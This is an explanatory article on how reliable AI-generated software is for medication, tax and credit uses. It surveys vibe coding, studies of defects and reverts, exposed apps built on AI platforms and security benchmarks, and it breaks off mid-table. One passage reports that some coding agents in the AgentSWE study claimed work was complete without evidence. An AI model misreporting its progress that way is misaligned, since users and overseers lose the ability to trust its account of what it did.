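# Reliability of AI-generated software for medication, tax and credit

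## What is model-written software, and when does its failure harm people?

Model-written code is program code that a large language model produces, whether or not a person later reads or edits it. A large language model is an AI system that learns from a very large body of text and can then write text, including program code, on request. Since about 2024, people who cannot program have been able to get a working app by describing it in ordinary English. The app may be a workout log or a wedding seating plan, but it may also work out when a patient may take the next painkiller, how much tax a freelancer owes, or which loan applicants a small lender should turn away.

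### How a program gets made

Programmers usually divide software development into six steps. The first is a requirement, which states somebody's need in everyday words, such as "the car park should charge drivers by the hour." A specification then states what the program must do to meet that need, precisely enough to judge whether the program is correct. The next steps are writing the code and testing it, which means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. In a team, new code normally arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it joins the main program. Release puts the program into use. Maintenance is all the work after that, including repairs and updates for new prices or laws. It sometimes includes a revert, a change that undoes an earlier one, and researchers often count reverts as a rough sign of faulty code.

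Models were first used for the coding step in this sequence and are now used for the steps around it. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) traces this history. In 2021 OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of 164 short Python problems on the first try, and the products that followed completed lines that a programmer had already begun. The large change came in 2024 and 2025 with coding agents, which are models that edit files, run programs and tests, and repeat these steps until they judge the task done or reach an obstacle that needs a person. According to *When the Vibes Are Off* (Kemper, 2025), agents also design a program's overall structure, choose ready-made components and explain the finished code to the user. Browser-based builders such as Lovable and Bolt.new also handle release, so a user who types a description gets back a running web application with its own address.

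Someone who asks a model to write software still has to say what the program should do, but often neither the user nor the model writes a specification. The user types a few sentences, and the model fills the gaps with guesses. If the same model writes the tests, they may rest on the same guesses. Without a written specification, people can judge the program only by a general impression that it works.

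### Vibe coding, and programming with AI help

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025 for programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". He described accepting every change the model proposed without reading it, pasting error messages back without comment, and asking for random changes when a bug would not go away. He thought this was fine for throwaway weekend projects.

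Within weeks, people were using the term "vibe coding" for any programming that involved a model. Simon Willison (2025), a professional programmer, objected in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*. In the strict sense, vibe coding means building software by describing it to a model and using the code without reading it. If a person has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and can explain it, Willison considers that ordinary software development, even if a model wrote the code. In his own serious work, he adds no code to a project unless he could explain to somebody else exactly what it does.

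In *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources and found that the sources differ on how much checking vibe coding involves. Their minimum definition requires only that a person state the intent in natural language and that a model write and revise the code. Karpathy's original definition adds that the person mostly skips reading the code and accepts or rejects it by how it behaves. A finding about "vibe coders" may therefore concern people who test carefully, so it helps to check which definition a study used.

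People who choose not to read the code also differ from people who can't. Karpathy could have opened the files at any time. An untrained operator, meaning a person who directs a model to write software but cannot read or systematically test the result, can only prompt the model again when something looks wrong. The literature covers this group less than one might expect. Of the 239 sources in the review by Siddeeq and colleagues that bear on what vibe coding is, only 33 describe it as development by people without programming training.

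Professional programmers have also begun to review less of the code that models write. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), Willison admits that he no longer reviews every line that agents write, even for software in real use. He compares this to relying on another team's work in a large company, where people read the documentation, use the software, and look at the code only when something goes wrong. The comparison bothers him because a coding agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. He also worries that each success makes him more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment.

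Even Willison doesn't read every line, so the distinction must also depend on whether somebody answers for the software and is equipped to do so. Karpathy makes about the same distinction in remarks quoted in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. He contrasts vibe coding, which lets everyone make some software, with "agentic engineering", in which professionals use agents but remain as responsible for the product as they were before. An engineer who leaves a routine function unread still knows which functions are not routine, but an untrained operator mostly doesn't.

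### What coding agents can do in late 2026

The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Early in 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimated a time horizon of roughly 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide margin of error. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. A programmer could probably write a simple dose reminder or tax calculator in a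 few days at most, which is well within that range.

A 50% success rate is too low for medication software, and the horizon is shorter at higher success rates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success and found that those extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than what OpenAI reports from its own internal work and 41 times longer than what Google reports from its own.

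Agents also do much better when someone has already defined what counts as done. SWE-CoWork, a benchmark from November 2026, placed 11 models in a simulated software company where requirements were scattered among 26 simulated colleagues and sometimes conflicted. Faisal reports in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (2026) that the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that show whether a change fixes the problem but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could build other agents from a written requirement, and none came close to meeting it in full. Some of the agents they built handled little beyond the visible examples, and some coding agents reported work as complete without evidence.

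These tasks are harder than building a personal medication app, and none of the figures measures how often such an app is defective. But an untrained operator will have trouble noticing these particular faults, because a program that handles the visible examples will look finished.

### Defects, failures and how anyone would know

Suppose the car park's specification sets the price at $3 for each hour or part of an hour, but the model writes code that rounds the stay to the nearest hour. A driver who stays two hours and ten minutes owes $9. The program charges $6 instead.

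The rounding rule is a defect, a fault in a program that makes it behave wrongly under some conditions. A driver who stays two hours and forty minutes pays $9, which is correct, and so does anyone who stays exactly three hours. The program has the defect even when it charges these drivers correctly. A failure is a run in which the program gives a wrong result or none at all.

Some failures are much easier to notice than others. A second defect might make the code subtract the arrival hour from the departure hour without accounting for midnight. A car that arrived at 23:00 and left at 01:00 would then have stayed for minus 22 hours, and the machine would charge minus $66. Somebody would report that the same night. The $6 charge is a silent failure because the program finishes normally and gives a plausible but wrong result. The driver has no reason to complain, and the owner loses $3 each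 time until someone checks the books.

Now suppose the owner never wrote a specification and only typed "charge $3 an hour". The charge for two hours and ten minutes could reasonably be $9 (rounding up), $6 (rounding down) or $6.50 (charging by the minute). The model has to pick one, and there is no longer an answer to whether the code is defective, even if the owner is certain to be unhappy with two of the three charges.

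To catch the mistaken $6 charge, a tester needs a test oracle, which is a way of knowing the correct output for a given input. For a car park, the oracle is the tariff board and some mental arithmetic. The tester also has to choose an input that exposes the defect. An owner who tries a stay of exactly two hours won't find it, because $6 is the correct charge for that stay on every reading of the tariff.

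Where no oracle exists, testers sometimes use a metamorphic test, which checks how the outputs for related inputs should compare, for example that a longer stay never costs less. This test exposes the midnight defect but not the rounding defect. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, would expose both, but only if the specification contains the words "or part of an hour". If the wording were "nearest hour" instead, the proof would succeed and the driver would still pay $6.

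*Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a blog post about METR's method, argues that the most important question about giving a model a month-long task is whether one has a test oracle, meaning a way to tell whether the software's output is correct. Real software work often lacks one. Among high-stakes calculations, the oracle for a medication dose might be a pharmacist, and the oracle for a tax bill is the tax code plus someone who can apply it to the case. A credit flag on a single applicant may have no oracle at the time of the decision, because nobody yet knows whether that applicant would repay.

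Software can fail silently even when the arithmetic is simple. *Vibe Coding vs Agentic Engineering* retells an example from one of Karpathy's own apps, where an agent tried to match customers' payment accounts to their login accounts by email address. This works for customers who use the same address for both, but a customer who pays with one address and logs in with another could appear not to have paid. There would be no error message, because the code would be doing what the model wrote it to do.

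### From safety-critical to high-stakes

Engineers traditionally reserve the term "safety-critical" for systems whose failure can directly kill or injure people, or gravely damage property or the environment. Aircraft flight controls and pacemakers are the standard examples. Their software acts directly on the physical world, moving a control surface or timing a pulse without a person checking the output first. Makers of such systems must supply assurance, meaning the evidence and procedures that justify relying on a system for a stated use. They often present it as a safety case, which uses that evidence in a structured argument that the system is safe enough for that use. Long-standing standards set out how much evidence the most dangerous parts need.

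A medication tracker only displays an instruction, such as "take 2 tablets now", which a person then follows. A tax calculator produces a figure that someone copies onto a return, and a credit flag is a label, such as "high risk", that a loan officer or another program acts on. In each case, harm can occur when a person or program acts on a plausible but wrong number or label, and much of that harm is not physical. The wider term "high-stakes software" covers all three, as well as pacemaker software. It means software whose wrong output can injure someone, cost them money or deny them something they are entitled to.

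A person who acts on the software's output can catch only some of its errors. Someone whose tracker recommends 400 tablets will ignore it, just as the driver would dismiss a charge of minus $66. But if it recommends two tablets when the right number is one, they may well take two. A label such as "high risk" is even harder to doubt than a number, because a patient can check a dose against the box, while an applicant has nothing to check the label against.

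Advice for beginners doesn't always identify which software could harm people. Willison's 2026 rule of thumb is that vibe coding is fine for a personal tool whose bugs hurt only its maker, but grossly irresponsible for software that other people will rely on. That rule allows someone to vibe code a tracker for their own heart medication. His 2025 test was whether a bug could cost anybody reputation, money "or something worse", and it is better for medication because the tracker would fail it.

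| Software | Who bears the harm | When the error shows | Whether correction is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication tracker | The patient, who may also be the operator | Within hours after a large overdose; perhaps after weeks, or never, when a small error repeats and its effects resemble the illness | Sometimes, if someone notices early; not after lasting injury or death |
| Tax calculator | The taxpayer, or the public purse if the figure is too low | Often months or years later, when the authority checks the return; an overpayment may never come to light | Usually, through an amended return within the legal time limit, though interest and penalties may remain |
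| Credit flag | The applicant; also the lender, if the flag misses a bad risk | Possibly never for a wrongly refused applicant; over months or years for a bad loan | In part: the lender can remove the flag and reconsider, but the house may have gone to another buyer |

In the credit row, a lender finds out about its mistakes only on the loans it makes. When a defect makes it refuse people who would have repaid, no default appears in the accounts, and the flag can seem to work well. The other two rows mostly lack this problem.

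In all three rows, the harm also depends on how many people the software affects. When a clerk misreads a rule, a colleague may still get the same kind of case right, but a program that contains the same mistake gets every matching case wrong in the same way for as long as it runs. The mistake affects one patient if the program runs on one person's phone. In a lender's application system, it could affect thousands of people, who would have no reason to compare their results.

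## How does unchecked code reach a high-stakes system?

When a hospital or lender buys or commissions software, several people normally review it before anyone relies on it. In TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore*, Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, lists the usual reviews as governance, procurement, architecture, security and change management (the sign-off before a working system is altered). Most of these reviews start only when somebody requests something, such as a budget, a server or a release date. Someone who can build and publish an app from a browser may never need to make such a request, and so may not trigger these reviews.

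### When colleagues adopt one person's tool

Suppose a hospital doctor often prescribes prednisone, a steroid that many patients have to stop gradually. Working out the schedule by hand is tedious, so the doctor asks an AI model to write a calculator. *The software we deserve* (Healthy Debate, 2025), by the student Aidan Barreirinha and the resident physician Colin Whaley, lists prednisone calculators of this kind among the tools that clinicians have already built. The doctor in this example compares the first few schedules with the ones they would have written themselves, which is a real test because they can judge whether the schedules are right. A colleague then asks for the link, and may use the calculator without making the same comparison.

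Suppose also that the doctor always prescribes 5 mg tablets and the calculator prints the schedule as a number of tablets. The colleague's patient has 1 mg tablets at home, so "Take 4 tablets" results in a dose of 4 mg instead of 20 mg, and nothing on the screen looks odd.

In a software team, somebody would have asked who else was going to use the program and tried it on their cases, which programmers call acceptance testing. The doctor skips this step when sending the link, because it feels like doing a colleague a favour rather than releasing software. The colleague probably assumes that a tool already in use on another ward has been checked in some way.

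Formal review doesn't reliably catch such tools either. Pogorelec (2026), in *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet*, reports on a survey of 151 healthcare leaders by Paubox, a company that sells secure email to healthcare organisations. Nearly nine in ten said their security or compliance staff always or usually check AI-written code that involves patient data before it is released. Yet seven in ten had found an AI-built tool handling such data without IT or security knowing. Both answers can be true, because reviewers see only what someone submits. Paubox did not ask whether the reviewed code caused problems, so the survey doesn't show how well review works. It also leaves out tools that need no patient data, like the prednisone calculator.

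### When a practice replaces the product it used to buy

A medical practice that buys a patient management system can ask the supplier where records will be stored, who can read them, and whether anyone outside the company has tested the system's security by trying to break in. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA requires a contract called a business associate agreement before a vendor handles patient data. A practice that builds its own system becomes the manufacturer, so there is no procurement process and no supplier to question.

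Tobias Brunner, an IT engineer, described such a case in a March 2026 blog post, *An AI Vibe Coding Horror Story*. Someone at a medical practice watched a video about how easy it is to build apps with coding agents, then built a patient management system for the practice. They imported the existing patient records, put the system on the internet, and added a feature that recorded conversations during appointments and sent the audio to AI services for summaries. Brunner examined the system and within about half an hour could read and change all of the patient data.

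Breaking in took little skill because the database had no access rules of its own. The rules about who could see which records were in the web page's code, which runs on the visitor's computer, so anyone who sent a request straight to the database got the records.

The maker had no easy way to know this, because the system worked on the maker's screen. Records loaded and summaries arrived. Finding the fault requires asking what happens when a request doesn't come through the page. Security reviewers ask this routinely, but an untrained operator has little reason to think of it. Brunner described a privacy failure, not a mistreated patient, but this kind of failure could also harm patients, since a stranger who can change records can change an allergy entry or a dose.

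### When a prototype becomes the real thing

In a professional team, a prototype normally runs on invented data until somebody decides it is ready for real users. Someone working without a team may never make that decision. For example, a clinic manager builds a small app to track follow-up calls. The invented patients look unconvincing, so the manager tests the app with last month's real patient list. A colleague wants to see the app, so the manager publishes it, which is the quickest way to get a link. Two people start entering their own cases. A few weeks later, the app holds the only up-to-date copy of the list, though nobody ever decided to put it into use.

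In the Paubox survey, 93% of respondents said that staff at least sometimes give coding assistants real patients' data while they are still working on a tool. Tom Levi, a security executive, told TechTarget that staff may also connect an entire folder to a tool that needs only five fields.

Careful developers can also drift into this middle state. In *Physician-Led AI Development in Primary Care*, the physician Nassehi describes a chatbot that took patients' histories before appointments in Norwegian general practice. Nassehi built it almost entirely by vibe coding, put it on a server that complied with European data protection law, and used it informally with about 20 patients before abandoning it. Informal use usually has no release date or sign-off.

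The design of the publishing step also matters. Grok, the AI assistant from SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), builds apps from a typed description, and the company tells users that they decide who can open each one. When the security company Claroc tried this with a paid account, the publishing step offered three access settings, with "Anyone with the link" already selected, according to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026). Such a link doesn't stay secret, because opening it makes the visitor's computer look up the app's address in DNS, the internet's directory of names, and some services record these lookups and let their users search them.

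Claroc found 37,571 Grok-built apps online in November 2026 and could open 35,578 of them without signing in. Most were games, landing pages and calculators, but about one in ten contained internal business or personal data. One held an intensive care briefing on a patient. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Grok Build*, SpaceXSI replied that publishing takes several steps. Claroc answered that extra clicks protect nobody if open access is the default. Cornelißen also notes that Claroc sells security services for AI-built apps. Still, Claroc's comparison with ChatGPT is hard to dismiss, because a shared app there stayed on "Only me" until the researchers changed the setting.

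An app can have a login screen and still let strangers in. Claroc also had Grok build a customer list for a four-person sales team, and the app came with sign-in buttons. The code made everyone who signed in a member of the team before checking whether they belonged to it, so the check always passed. An uninvited account could view every customer, edit one record and delete another. An owner who tested the app by signing in would miss the defect, because it shows up only when someone tests with a stranger's account.

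### How many such apps are there?

The best-known count comes from the Israeli security firm Red Access, which reported in May 2026 that it had found more than 380,000 publicly accessible apps and web pages made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 looked corporate. In a partner article for The Hacker News (2026), Red Access wrote that more than 2,000 of those held sensitive corporate, operational or personal data without basic access controls. Often anyone who reached the address got administrator rights. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) gives 5,000 as the number with sensitive data, but the firm's own account and TechTarget both support the lower figure.

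Axios verified several of the apps. One contained internal financial information from a Brazilian bank, and another detailed active clinical trials across the UK for a health company. Red Access also reported a hospital app with summaries of doctor-patient conversations, and another with patient conversations from a long-term care facility for children. Some of the affected organisations were passing compliance audits at the time. This can happen because an app on a platform's own servers doesn't appear in any inventory that an auditor would be likely to request.

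The platforms disputed what the numbers mean. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that users choose whether an app is public, that public apps are expected to be reachable, and that Red Access had given the company only 24 hours before going to the press. Base44 said that Red Access had deliberately withheld the addresses Base44 needed to examine the apps, and that the owners of two apps had made them public on purpose. Lovable also said it had received no addresses or technical details to act on, though it was still investigating. Netlify did not respond to Axios.

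The platforms are probably right that most of the 380,000 assets were public on purpose, and the 2,000 serious cases are only about 0.5% of the total. Red Access also sells a product that detects such apps. But a hospital is very unlikely to have published its patients' conversations on purpose, and some of the apps that Axios had viewed went offline within days, after the companies heard about them.

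Red Access and Claroc both looked at who could open an app, not at whether its calculations were right. A missing login suggests that nobody competent reviewed the app, in which case probably nobody checked its formulas either. But having a login doesn't show that anyone checked the formulas. Neither count would include a dose calculator with a good login and a wrong formula.

### Spreadsheets came first

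Since the 1980s, staff without programming training have used spreadsheets to build software for their own work. A spreadsheet formula is code, but usually nobody writes a specification for it or reviews it. In *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, last revised in 2008, Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii collected audits of spreadsheets in real use. The more careful audits found errors in close to nine in ten spreadsheets. One of those audits, by the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand, counted only errors that threw a result off by at least 5% and found them in 21 of 23 spreadsheets.

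These totals sound like gross carelessness, but the error rate per formula is low. Panko's estimate is that even careful developers get 1% or more of their formulas wrong. If each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a sheet with 200 formulas has at least one error is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. Somebody who checks ten formulas in that sheet will most likely find nothing wrong.

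In 2012, one of JPMorgan Chase's offices lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. The office had recently switched to a new model for estimating how much its portfolio could lose in a day. According to the bank's own investigation, published in January 2013, the model ran through a series of spreadsheets, with staff copying and pasting data from one to the next, and its developer had never built such a model before. The bank's model reviewers had approved the model, but one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate went from 4 to 6, the correct result was 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, but the spreadsheet gave 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. The traders' positions caused the loss, but the error helped make those positions look acceptable by understating their risk.

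Panko's rates describe people typing formulas, so they may not apply to code that a model writes. A model may well make fewer slips than a tired analyst. But the newer tools are worse in two other ways. A colleague can click on a spreadsheet cell and see its formula, whereas an app's logic is in files that an untrained operator can't read. An app can also have a public address on its first day, while a spreadsheet usually stays within an organisation until someone sends it out.

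### The argument for letting clinicians build

Barreirinha and Whaley make a good case for clinicians being involved in making software. Installing an electronic record system can cost close to $100 million for a large group of hospitals in Canada, and a feature that fits one clinic's way of working may cost extra or not exist. A clinician can now make a prototype for less than US$30. Robert Pearl, a physician, argues that large vendors have built almost all of the software doctors use, and that doctors could design simple tools that better reflect how they practise.

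The argument is strongest when the tool is compared with what it would replace. No vendor is likely to sell a prednisone calculator for a single ward, so without the tool the doctor does the sums in a spreadsheet, or in their head at the end of a shift. A calculator with a defect could still produce fewer wrong doses than either method. The doctor also knows what a correct schedule looks like, so they start closer to a specification than a vendor's analyst would.

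Barreirinha and Whaley cite open-source medical calculators as a precedent. These once raised similar worries about errors and liability, and many are now standard practice. The comparison is only partly fair, because a typical medical calculator applies a published formula that any reader can check by hand, and it has many users who might notice errors. A private tool on one ward has a handful of users and perhaps no published formula. The precedent is therefore most relevant where clinicians publish their tools and the rules behind them. In a comment under the article, Derek Ritz objected that recognising errors made by code-writing models takes expertise in health informatics, and that healthcare regulations also apply to digital tools.

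The two authors concede that clinicians may miss subtle errors, and they would keep vibe-coded tools away from personal health information and limit them to low-risk uses unless the rules change. Keeping the tools away from health information protects privacy but does not improve accuracy. The prednisone calculator uses no such information and can still give a patient a fifth of the intended dose. Their proposal that IT departments work with clinicians and treat such tools as cheap pilot projects is more useful here, because a second person would see the tool before a whole ward depends on it. A ban might reduce this oversight, since Levi warns that blocking everything usually pushes the work to places that security staff cannot see.

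## How often is model-written code defective?

Panko could give an error rate for spreadsheets because auditors had gone through real ones and worked out what the formulas should have been. The large studies of model-written code instead count signs of trouble that a computer can find across thousands of projects, such as how often programmers undo a change. None of them measured code for doses, tax bills or credit flags. Most looked at changes to popular open-source projects, whose maintainers (the people in charge of the code) usually check a change before merging it into the main program.

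### What researchers count

The car park program described earlier rounds each stay to the nearest hour, although the tariff charges for every part of an hour. An agent could have written that rule, and a programmer could have merged it without noticing the mistake.

A count of reverts would include this change only if somebody noticed the missing money and undid the change. Researchers usually find reverts by searching the short messages that programmers attach to their changes. These searches miss cases where a programmer fixes the rule by rewriting it and doesn't mention a revert. They also pick up changes that somebody undid for other reasons, such as when a feature was unpopular.

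The usual method for tracing a bug to the change that introduced it is known as SZZ. It searches the messages attached to code changes for words such as "fix" or "crash", finds the lines that each repair altered, and identifies the earlier change that last touched them as the source of the bug. It can't trace bugs that nobody has repaired yet, and it makes many mistakes. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, report that the version they used had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67 in an earlier evaluation, which means that only 39% of the changes it flagged had introduced a bug, and it missed a third of the changes that had.

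Static analysis doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. A program scans the code without running it and warns about patterns that often cause trouble, such as a password written into the code. It can cover a million lines, but it wouldn't flag rounding to the nearest hour, even where that is a mistake, because the code itself is ordinary. The patterns can also produce false warnings. While building a catalogue of security patterns for *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) had to tighten one that matched harmless lines and inflated the count in its category about 150-fold.

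An automated review tool comments on a pull request much as a colleague would. It might flag the rounding if it could compare the code with the tariff, but its count of "issues" also includes untidy names and spacing. A security auditor looks for ways a stranger could read or change data, and the rounding rule doesn't create any.

All five counts could therefore miss the $6 charge. None of them compares the program's output with the correct answer, because nobody has a test oracle (a way to determine the correct output) at this scale.

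### More issues, and more severe ones

The plainest result against model-written code comes from CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), which compared 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that didn't. The company sorted the problems it found into its own categories. It counted an average of 10.83 issues per pull request in the AI group, about 1.7 times the 6.45 in the other group.

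The two groups differed most in readability, which doesn't affect what a program computes. But logic and correctness problems were also 75% more common in the AI group, and error-handling problems were nearly twice as common. A typical error-handling problem is a missing check for an empty value, which could lead a calculator to treat a blank weight as zero. CodeRabbit also found 1.4 to 1.7 times as many critical and major issues in the AI group.

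CodeRabbit sells a tool for reviewing code and recommends it at the end of the post. It also couldn't confirm who wrote each pull request, so it counted one as human if it saw no sign of AI. Some of the 150 it counted as human may therefore be partly model-written, which would probably make the gap look smaller than it is.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming*, got a more mixed result from the internal development logs of a large Chinese carmaker that had adopted an assistant similar to GitHub Copilot. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how an outcome changed for adopters and non-adopters over the same period, so that trends affecting both groups cancel out. Adoption brought no statistically significant fall in defect density, the number of defects for a given amount of code, and the defects were more severe.

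Defects also varied with how programmers used the assistant. Those who asked it questions in a chat had more defects, and those who accepted its completions as they typed had fewer, but in both groups the defects were more severe. The chat result is more worrying here because an untrained operator works by chat. But programmers may well turn to chat for harder problems, which produce more defects whatever the assistant does.

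Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied the same design to open-source projects. They matched 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool with 606 similar projects that had no agent, and 117 projects that already used AI-equipped code editors with 73 others. After agents arrived, static-analysis warnings rose by about 18% and cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by about 39%. The analysis adjusts for each project's line count, so the increases shouldn't simply reflect more code.

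The complexity result is stronger than the warnings result, because the rise in warnings was not statistically significant in projects that already had AI editors. But complexity in those projects was already elevated two months before the first agent pull request. The agent can't have caused that early rise, and the authors call such early differences concerning. Complex code also isn't necessarily defective, though its defects are harder for the next reader to find, and if an app's owner can't read code, the only next reader may be another model.

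### Fewer reverts, and fewer traced bugs

Agents do better in studies that track what happens after code is merged. Kraishan followed 37,623 pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025 by five commercial agents and a group of human programmers. The programmers' pull requests came from projects that also received agents' work. The table gives the share of pull requests that maintainers merged, calculated from Kraishan's counts, and the share of merged changes that were reverted within 90 days.

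| Author | Pull requests opened | Merged | Reverted after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% |
| Human programmers | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differ from the human programmers by more than chance would explain, and they differ in opposite directions. All the absolute rates may be too high, especially for agents that people use on frequently changed files. Kraishan looked for revert messages among later changes to the file that each pull request had altered most, so reverts of other people's work on that file could apparently count too.

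Kraishan also searched the added code for security "smells", patterns that suggest a weakness without proving one. Kraishan found them in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its pull requests were also far larger, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for people, which gave each one more chances to contain a smell.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues instead used bug tracing to compare 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, drawn from the same Python projects and periods. They split each project's period of agent use into quarters. In every quarter, a smaller share of the agents' pull requests contained a change that SZZ identified as the source of a later bug, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter, and tiny even there. SZZ is wrong about most of the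 changes it flags, so its errors could easily hide a real difference of moderate size. "No clear difference" is therefore a fairer reading than "better".

Khosravani and Mockus (2026) compiled the largest dataset for *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searching more than 180 million code repositories for traces of agents. They could assess quality for three agents. Programmers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits (individual saved changes), compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For Aider, the rates were 0.17% for the agent and 0.90% for humans. Programmers reverted OpenHands' commits more often than human ones, at 1.38% compared with 1.03%.

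Khosravani and Mockus then took bugs that people had fixed and checked who had made the previous change to the same file. Claude Code had made that change only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict, and the other two agents had also made it less often than their shares would predict. The count covers only bugs that people fixed, so it leaves out any that Claude Code introduced and then fixed itself.

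The study's least favourable result is for bug-fix density, the share of a project's commits that repair bugs. It rose in 18 of 20 projects after they adopted Claude Code, by a median of 9.9 percentage points. It rose by 2.3 points for OpenHands and fell slightly for Aider. Claude Code may have introduced more bugs that then needed repair, or people may have given it repairs they had been putting off. The second explanation fits the finding that 55.4% of Claude Code's commits had bug-fixing words in their messages, against 41.8% of human commits. With about 20 projects per agent and no control group, the data can't separate the two explanations.

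One study of merged code is less favourable still. According to Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, Popescu and colleagues studied about 110,000 pull requests and found that agents' code was less likely to survive than human code and needed more later changes. Kraishan, however, found that code from each of the five agents needed no more follow-up work per line than human code.

### Why the results conflict

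Much of the conflict probably comes from review. Maintainers merged only 43% of Copilot's pull requests, so its 12.5% revert rate covers only those that somebody had judged good enough. CodeRabbit counted issues in the pull requests themselves, and reviewers may remove many such issues before a merge. Agents could therefore submit more faulty code than people do and still have a similar revert rate, because maintainers reject or correct the worst of it. Nobody has confirmed this by counting both issues and reverts for the same set of pull requests.

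The low revert rates describe code that models wrote and reviewers checked. An untrained operator who works alone has only the model. Nobody rejected a first version of the prednisone calculator on technical grounds, for example. CodeRabbit's figures are closer to that situation, although the study is weaker.

People also give agents different work from their own. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents most often worked on documentation, testing and dependencies (ready-made components a program relies on). They matched agents and people by project and date but not by task, and correcting a user manual is very unlikely to introduce a calculation error. Kraishan likewise suggests that people may give agents small, well-specified jobs, but a request such as "build me an app that tracks my tablets" is neither small nor well specified.

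The mix of work researchers see from a single agent depends on whether they look at pull requests or direct commits. Khosravani and Mockus found that new features made up 45% of the Devin pull requests that they could classify, but only 21% of its direct commits. Bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the direct commits. Nearly all of Codex's visible work arrives as pull requests and nearly all of Claude Code's as direct commits, so studies that count only pull requests largely cover different products from studies that count only direct commits.

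A good deal of the code counted as "human" may have come from a model. Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 Claude Code commits when they searched only for its official account name, and 850,157 when they also searched commit messages. Tools that work inside a code editor often leave no trace, and neither do programmers who paste in a chatbot's answer. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84% of developers used or planned to use AI tools. Comparisons with "human" pull requests are therefore partly comparisons between two ways of using AI, which makes the difference between the groups look smaller.

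An average over all agents hides the differences between them. Codex made about three quarters of the merged agent changes whose reverts Kraishan counted, so a combined figure would mostly describe Codex. The pull request and commit data in these studies end between July 2025 and April 2026, before the newest models came out, and those models may well do better. Nearly all of the code is public, although *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) also found no rise in the share of changes reverted at a firm whose developers doubled their output with AI.

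On this evidence, code that an agent writes and a competent maintainer merges seems about as reliable as a human colleague's, though agents differ widely. The evidence on unreviewed code is thinner and suggests more faults.

### Working code that isn't secure

Security needs separate treatment because a program can do everything its owner asked and still give strangers access, as the medical practice's patient system did. Ordinary tests check only that the program does what it should, so they don't reveal whether an attacker can get in.

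Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes to test whether code written by AI agents is secure as well as functional. They found features in real open-source projects that a programmer had written with a security hole and somebody had later repaired. They removed each feature, described it in ordinary language without mentioning the hole, and asked an agent to write it again. One set of tests checked whether the feature worked, and another, mostly from the original repair, checked whether the hole was back. The published version has 186 such tasks.

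One task was a password check in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The agent's version gave the right answers, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The secure version first runs a dummy check that takes as long as a real one. An attacker can use the difference in response time to work out which usernames exist. An untrained operator could log in many times without noticing the flaw.

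Claude 4 Sonnet, running in a framework called SWE-agent, produced the most working solutions of any combination tested. It solved 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent which type of weakness to avoid, the secure share rose to only 15.1% and the working share fell to 55.4%. Most untrained operators couldn't give such a warning because they wouldn't know which weakness to name.

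Claude 4 Sonnet dates from May 2025, and newer models do much better. The security company Endor Labs runs its own 200-task version of the test and excludes from the score a few tasks whose security tests require details nobody could reasonably guess. The figures up to April come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and those for September come from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*.

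| Tested in 2026 | Agent and model | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
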